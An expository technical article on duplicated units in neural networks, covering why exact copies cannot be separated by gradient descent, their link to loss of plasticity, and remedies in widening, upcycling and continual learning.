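Merging redundant units after training reduces the memory and arithmetic needed to run the network, but those units have already taken part in every training step. In the opening example, they add about 4.8 million operations per training example and 1.6 million per input in use. The merged network must process three times as many inputs as the original processed in training to save as many operations as the surplus units used there.

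Compressing a network can itself take a lot of computation. Chen and Xu's MobileNetV2 was ready for its first merger after 293 training steps, and that merger took 45 more. The last merger began at step 15,200, so almost all the training went into shrinking the network further, although the later steps ran on smaller versions of it.

Training the small network from the start would avoid the waste, but it doesn't always work, since extra width can help training avoid poor solutions. When Chen and Xu trained a combustion network of the final size directly, it failed to converge in the turbulent-flame simulation. The merged network had the advantage of 20,000 training steps over four stages, but the result suggests that the surplus units may have been useful during training.

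Another option is to compress the network while it trains. *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (2026) compares this with pruning afterwards, using the same measure of each channel's usefulness. On a task of predicting text one character at a time, compression during training gave a perplexity of 2.61, against 3.19 for pruning afterwards, with the same number of steps and amount of arithmetic. Without a penalty favouring smaller networks, training could spread useful work so evenly that every channel was needed.

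Merging copies partway through training would save computation in every later step. Zhang and colleagues merged copies at a plateau, which preserved their digit classifier's behaviour at that point. But when training starts from small weights, merging too early could remove the units that would have formed new groups later.

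## How copied units limit later learning and how to separate them

Extra units can serve as a reserve for later tasks, but not if they are exact copies, because gradient descent changes exact copies in the same way on every new task and they never come to do different jobs. This is one suspected cause of loss of plasticity, where a network trained for a long time learns new tasks less well than a freshly initialised network of the same design. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, because a network can remember its old tasks and still learn new ones badly.

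### Why copies stay together on a new task

Joudaki and colleagues describe the trap in terms of blocks of units. All units in a block have the same activation and the same backward error on every input. The backward error measures how much the loss would change with a small change in a unit's weighted sum. A weight's gradient is the sending unit's activation times the receiving unit's backward error, so all the weights from one block to another have the same gradient and change by the same amount.

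The weights themselves can differ. In this example, units 1 and 2 form one block and send signals to units 3 and 4, which form another:

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| To unit 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Column sum | 4 | 4 | |

If units 1 and 2 both have activation h, units 3 and 4 both receive 4h, because each row of weights sums to 4. If units 3 and 4 both have backward error δ, units 1 and 2 both receive 4δ, because each column also sums to 4. The gradient for each of the four weights is hδ. If hδ = 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, every weight falls by 0.2. Each row and column sum therefore falls from 4 to 3.6, so the sums stay equal and the units remain copies.

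Equal row sums alone would not keep the two units identical. If both rows were (3, 1), the row sums would still be 4, but the column sums would be 6 and 2. Unit 1 would receive three times as much error as unit 2, and the two would usually separate at the next step.

Earlier definitions required all the weights between two blocks to be equal, for example all 2. The theorem of Joudaki and colleagues requires only equal sums of weights for every pair of connected blocks, so a search for units with equal weights can miss some trapped units.

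The argument doesn't depend on the data, so a new task can't separate the units. Momentum and Adam can't separate them either if their running averages start out equal. Ordinary weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, so equal sums stay equal. Weight decay can break this equality if it is included in Adam's gradient averages, because weights of different sizes then have different averages.

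Copied units that training cannot separate add weights without adding independent ways for those weights to change. If two neighbouring layers of 200 units each consist of 100 pairs of copies, the 40,000 weights between them can change in only 10,000 independent ways, as many as between two layers of 100 distinct units.

### Experiments with cloned networks

To test the theorem, Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and then doubled their width. They copied hidden units in fully connected networks, channels in ResNets and other convolutional networks, and the entries of the feature vectors in Vision Transformers. Halving the copied units' outgoing weights kept all the activations the same. They then trained the enlarged networks for 500 more epochs on the same data.

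The researchers scored each group of copies by the share of the variance in its units' activations that the group's average explains. Identical units score 1. For a group of two units with the same mean and variance and correlation ρ, the score is (1 + ρ)/2, so uncorrelated units score 0.5 rather than 0.

Dropout and added noise separated the copies, but ordinary stochastic gradient descent and Adam did not, and normalisation layers didn't help. In the fully connected networks, a single step with noise 0.01 times the size of the gradient was enough to start the separation, and stronger noise generally sped it up. Vision Transformers also left the copied state after a small disturbance, but they stayed close to it.

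Such a small disturbance can be enough because a difference between two copies grows exponentially wherever the loss curves downwards away from the trap. If the difference grows by 1% per step, it takes about 460 steps to reach 1 from 0.01, and about 1,600 steps from 0.0000001. Where the loss curves upwards, gradient descent brings the copies back together after any small disturbance. Where the loss is nearly flat, the copies would separate very slowly. This may be what happened in the Vision Transformers, but Joudaki and colleagues leave measuring the curvature to future work.

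### Why dropout both separates and aligns units

Dropout separates exact copies, but its long-run penalty draws units together. Both can happen because the random changes stay about the same size however close the units are, while the penalty's pull weakens as they get closer. Suppose each step adds a random change of about 0.001, in either direction, to the difference between two units, and the penalty removes 1% of that difference. The difference then settles at a typical size of about 0.007, so the units are no longer exact copies but are still near-duplicates.

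A new task can separate such a pair if it makes the difference between them grow by more than 1% per step. Dropout can therefore free trapped units even if it doesn't keep them different while the task stays the same. Its benefit for later learning is uncertain. Joudaki and colleagues found that it separated copies they had created deliberately, but had mixed or even harmful effects on a problem whose target kept changing.

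### Copies and the other causes of lost plasticity

Loss of plasticity can be severe. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on 2,000 tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet classes apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear network.

Researchers looked for the causes of declining accuracy in a less compute-intensive test with 800 tasks, each rearranging the pixels of MNIST in a new way. As accuracy fell, up to 25% of the units died, the average weight grew, and the effective rank of the layers dropped. None of these measures counts copied units. Even a low effective rank can have causes other than copying.

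A low effective rank doesn't seem to be the main problem. Dropout stopped the rank from falling after about 200 tasks, but the network still ended up less accurate than with plain training. Weight decay didn't stop the fall in rank, but it improved accuracy. Shrink-and-perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds a little noise at every update, prevented almost all of the loss in accuracy. It also kept the weights small, limited the number of dead units and halted the fall in rank, so we can't attribute its success to any one of these effects.

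Joudaki and colleagues counted duplicate units in four kinds of network trained on 40 tasks, each with five classes from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell, depending on the architecture. Two units counted as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activations was above 0.95, without subtracting the mean. By this test, two unrelated units whose activations average 5 with a standard deviation of 1 would count as duplicates, because their cosine similarity would be 25/26, or about 0.96. The test also ignores outgoing weights, so it can't show that the units were exact copies in the trap.

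*The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026) tests a method that removes and adds units throughout training. Each layer has a fixed budget, which the method divides among the units according to how much the next layer uses them. Every 100 updates, it removes units whose share has stayed too small and splits some of those with the largest shares. A new unit can be a noisy copy of its parent, a fresh random unit or a mixture of the two.

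The networks had three hidden layers and classified small greyscale images. Over 800 rearranged-pixel tasks, trained with Adam, the accuracy of a network that added fresh random units rose from 94.0% to 95.2%, while that of ordinary networks of similar size fell from about 94% to 91%. In a shorter test with 200 tasks, accuracy was 94.5% with fresh units and 90.8% with noisy copies. This test puts copies at a disadvantage, because rearranging the pixels makes the parent's incoming weights useless.

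Jin and Li also used a stream of 2,000 tasks in which digits, letters and Japanese characters recurred. With stochastic gradient descent and noisy copying, 36% of the established units in the second hidden layer and 42% in the third correlated at 0.9 or higher with another unit. With Adam, the share was at most 9%. Giving each new unit a combination of two parents' weights reduced the share to at most 9% in every setting. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in three of eight settings and did not measurably change in the other five. The networks also grew by 7% to 27%, so the gains may not come from having fewer duplicates.

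Inactive units and growing weights fit the loss of accuracy better than near-duplicates do. On the same stream, ordinary networks trained with Adam got worse, their output weights grew tenfold, and 68% and 51% of the units in the second and third hidden layers were inactive. With stochastic gradient descent, 32% and 23% were inactive, and accuracy hardly fell. Near-duplicates were most common with stochastic gradient descent, even though networks trained with it lost less plasticity. This suggests that copies were a minor cause here, but the comparison is indirect because Jin and Li counted duplicates in the growing networks and measured the decline in ordinary ones.

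### Training networks that start with identical features

Exact copies needn't cause lasting harm if something separates them early. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) built ConstNet, a convolutional network in which nearly all the weights start at zero and all the features in a layer are identical, and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs.

| Starting weights | What separates the features | Test accuracy |
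|---|---|---|
| Random | random starting weights | 95.40% |
| Identical features | 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| Identical features | rounding differences on the graphics processor | 95.37% |
| Identical features | nothing | 24.79% |

Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the order affects rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when worked from left to right, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. These tiny rounding errors were enough to separate the features. Joudaki and colleagues used a deterministic setting for their graphics processors, which would have removed this source of noise and may explain why their copies did not separate.

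Networks that started from identical features typically lagged by a few epochs and failed to train at all at high learning rates. On some hardware, they got stuck at 10% accuracy for a random number of epochs if rounding was the only source of noise. Adding dropout prevented the delays.

After training, the average similarity between filters, and so the amount of redundancy, was about the same in almost all layers whether the network started from random weights or identical features. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network that escapes the trap can learn as well as a fresh one. ConstNet could, but its copies had not been through any earlier training.

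Small differences must also be able to spread from layer to layer. A layer that averages all its inputs removes these differences, so inputs of 1.01 and 0.99 give an output of 1 in every unit. Blumenfeld and colleagues tested this in a second network with 13 adjustable layers, each set at the start either to pass its inputs on separately or to average them. Accuracy was 94.1% with no averaging layers, 87.9% with five and 44.9% with seven.

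### Widening a trained network

Engineers copy units deliberately to enlarge a trained network without losing what it has learned. The best-known method is Net2Net, which Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens introduced in 2015. As *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes it, Net2Net widens a layer as follows:

1. Choose an existing unit as the source for each new unit.
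2. Copy the source's incoming weights.
3. Rescale the outgoing weights so that all the copies together contribute as much as the original.
4. Optionally, add a little random noise to the new weights.

Without the noise, the wider network cannot be more capable than the original. *SPARKLING* (2026) calls this a symmetry lock. *Scaling Smart* (2024) applies a similar method to whole weight matrices in language models. To double a layer's inputs and outputs, it arranges four copies of the matrix in a square and halves all the values. The result meets the strict definition of copies, in which all the weights between two blocks are equal.

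Splitting the outgoing weights unequally lets the copies learn different things without changing the network's output at the time of the split. *LEMON* (2023) points out that Net2Net and a similar method, bert2BERT, give each of two copies half of the original outgoing weight, and it uses unequal shares instead. If the outgoing weights are 2 and 1, for example, the gradient for the first copy's incoming weights is twice the second's.

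Unequal shares work less well in two cases. If the original network is at a critical point, both gradients are zero on the full training set, and only random batches or new data can separate the copies. Training with Adam also weakens the effect, because Adam divides each update by the typical size of the gradient. Gradients in the ratio 2 to 1 therefore produce nearly equal first steps, and the copies separate only as the ratio between their outgoing weights changes.

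### Copying a layer into several experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, several feed-forward networks called experts replace each feed-forward layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Upcycling builds such a model from an ordinary trained one by copying each feed-forward layer into all the experts that replace it. The copies can diverge because they receive different tokens, but they can be slow to specialise.

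*Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making the experts different, using layers of eight experts with two active per token. Its own method picks a random half of the units in each expert and redraws all their weights, using the mean and standard deviation of the weights it replaces. Each expert keeps the other half, so any two experts still share about a quarter of the original units.

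The table gives the average score on 12 Japanese and English tasks after training on 500 billion tokens. The column headings give the size of the original model.

| Starting point of the experts | 152 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model trained from random weights | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise on half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
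| Copies with half the units redrawn | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| All expert units redrawn | 18.9 | 38.9 |

All five versions used the same amount of computation at a given size, excluding the original model's training. Exact copies scored lower than experts with entirely new weights, so at this length of training, inherited knowledge helped less than differences between experts. Redrawing half the units gave the experts some of both. In shorter runs, redrawing 10% or 25% of the units did better early on, but redrawing half overtook it.

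Exact copying also left most experts underused. With one load-balancing rule, the router always chose the same two experts in every layer. Another rule reduced this imbalance but didn't clearly improve the loss, so uneven use alone doesn't explain the slower learning.

In the largest test, a mixture-of-experts model built from a 3.7-billion-parameter model scored 44.4, almost the same as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model's 44.5. Nakamura and colleagues put its training compute at about a quarter of the larger model's. That figure assumes the 3.7-billion-parameter model is already available, and including the compute used to train it raises the share to about 63%.

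### Comparing the remedies

The methods differ in whether they can separate exact copies, how much they disturb the network and how much computation they add.

| Method | Separates exact copies | Effect on the output at first | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the gradients or weights | yes, unless training pulls them back | small | small |
| Unequal outgoing weights | yes, if the gradients are not zero | none | none |
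| Redrawing some units | yes | large, unless their contribution was small | small |
| Penalty on correlations | no | none | large in wide layers |
| Removing the permutation symmetry | yes | small | small |

Adding noise is the simplest remedy, but the amount needs tuning. Dohare and colleagues found that shrink-and-perturb was sensitive to the amount of noise, and that too much brought back the loss of plasticity. The noise from random batch sampling can't replace added noise because it doesn't separate exact copies and, as Ziyin showed, can pull near-copies together.

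Redrawing units is a stronger intervention. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation repeatedly redraws the incoming weights of a few little-used units and sets their outgoing weights to zero. It scores units mainly by the size of their activations and outgoing weights, and replaces those with low scores. If four copies share a job equally, each scores about a quarter as high as one unit doing the whole job, so the method is more likely to replace them. But it could leave two large copies in place, because it doesn't check whether units do the same job.

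Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on a stream of 5 million examples, using plain stochastic gradient descent for the first half and continual backpropagation for the second. After the switch, the share of near-duplicate units and the error fell, and the effective rank rose. Wider networks had more duplicates and showed a larger difference between the two methods. But in the rearranged-pixel test of Dohare and colleagues, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, so it is unclear whether extra width helps or hurts.

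A penalty on correlations cannot separate exact copies unless noise first makes them differ. If the penalty is the squared correlation of two units, it equals cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their centred activations. Its slope is −sin 2θ, which is zero when the units are identical. At 1° the slope is only 3.5% of its maximum, so the penalty does little to separate units that are nearly identical.

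The computation needed for such a penalty grows with the square of the layer's width. A layer of 4,000 units has about 8 million pairs, and comparing them all takes about 8 million multiplications per example, as many as the feed-forward block in the previous section needs to compute its output. There is also little evidence that a penalty would help, since the one Nanda and colleagues tried barely changed redundancy. The optimiser Muon makes the directions in each update matrix perpendicular, but *SPARKLING* shows that it also cannot separate two identical blocks, because its calculation treats them identically.

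Removing the symmetry eliminates the trap itself. For example, weight decay could pull each unit towards its own small random vector instead of towards zero. Swapping two units would then change the penalised loss, and two units with equal weights would have different gradients. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) proposes a general method called syre, which removes almost all the low-capacity states that symmetries create and doesn't require researchers to identify the symmetries first. In cases where such states were a particular concern, removing the symmetries was associated with better training or performance. Units can still end up with similar functions after the symmetry is gone, because dropout and the task itself can favour similarity.
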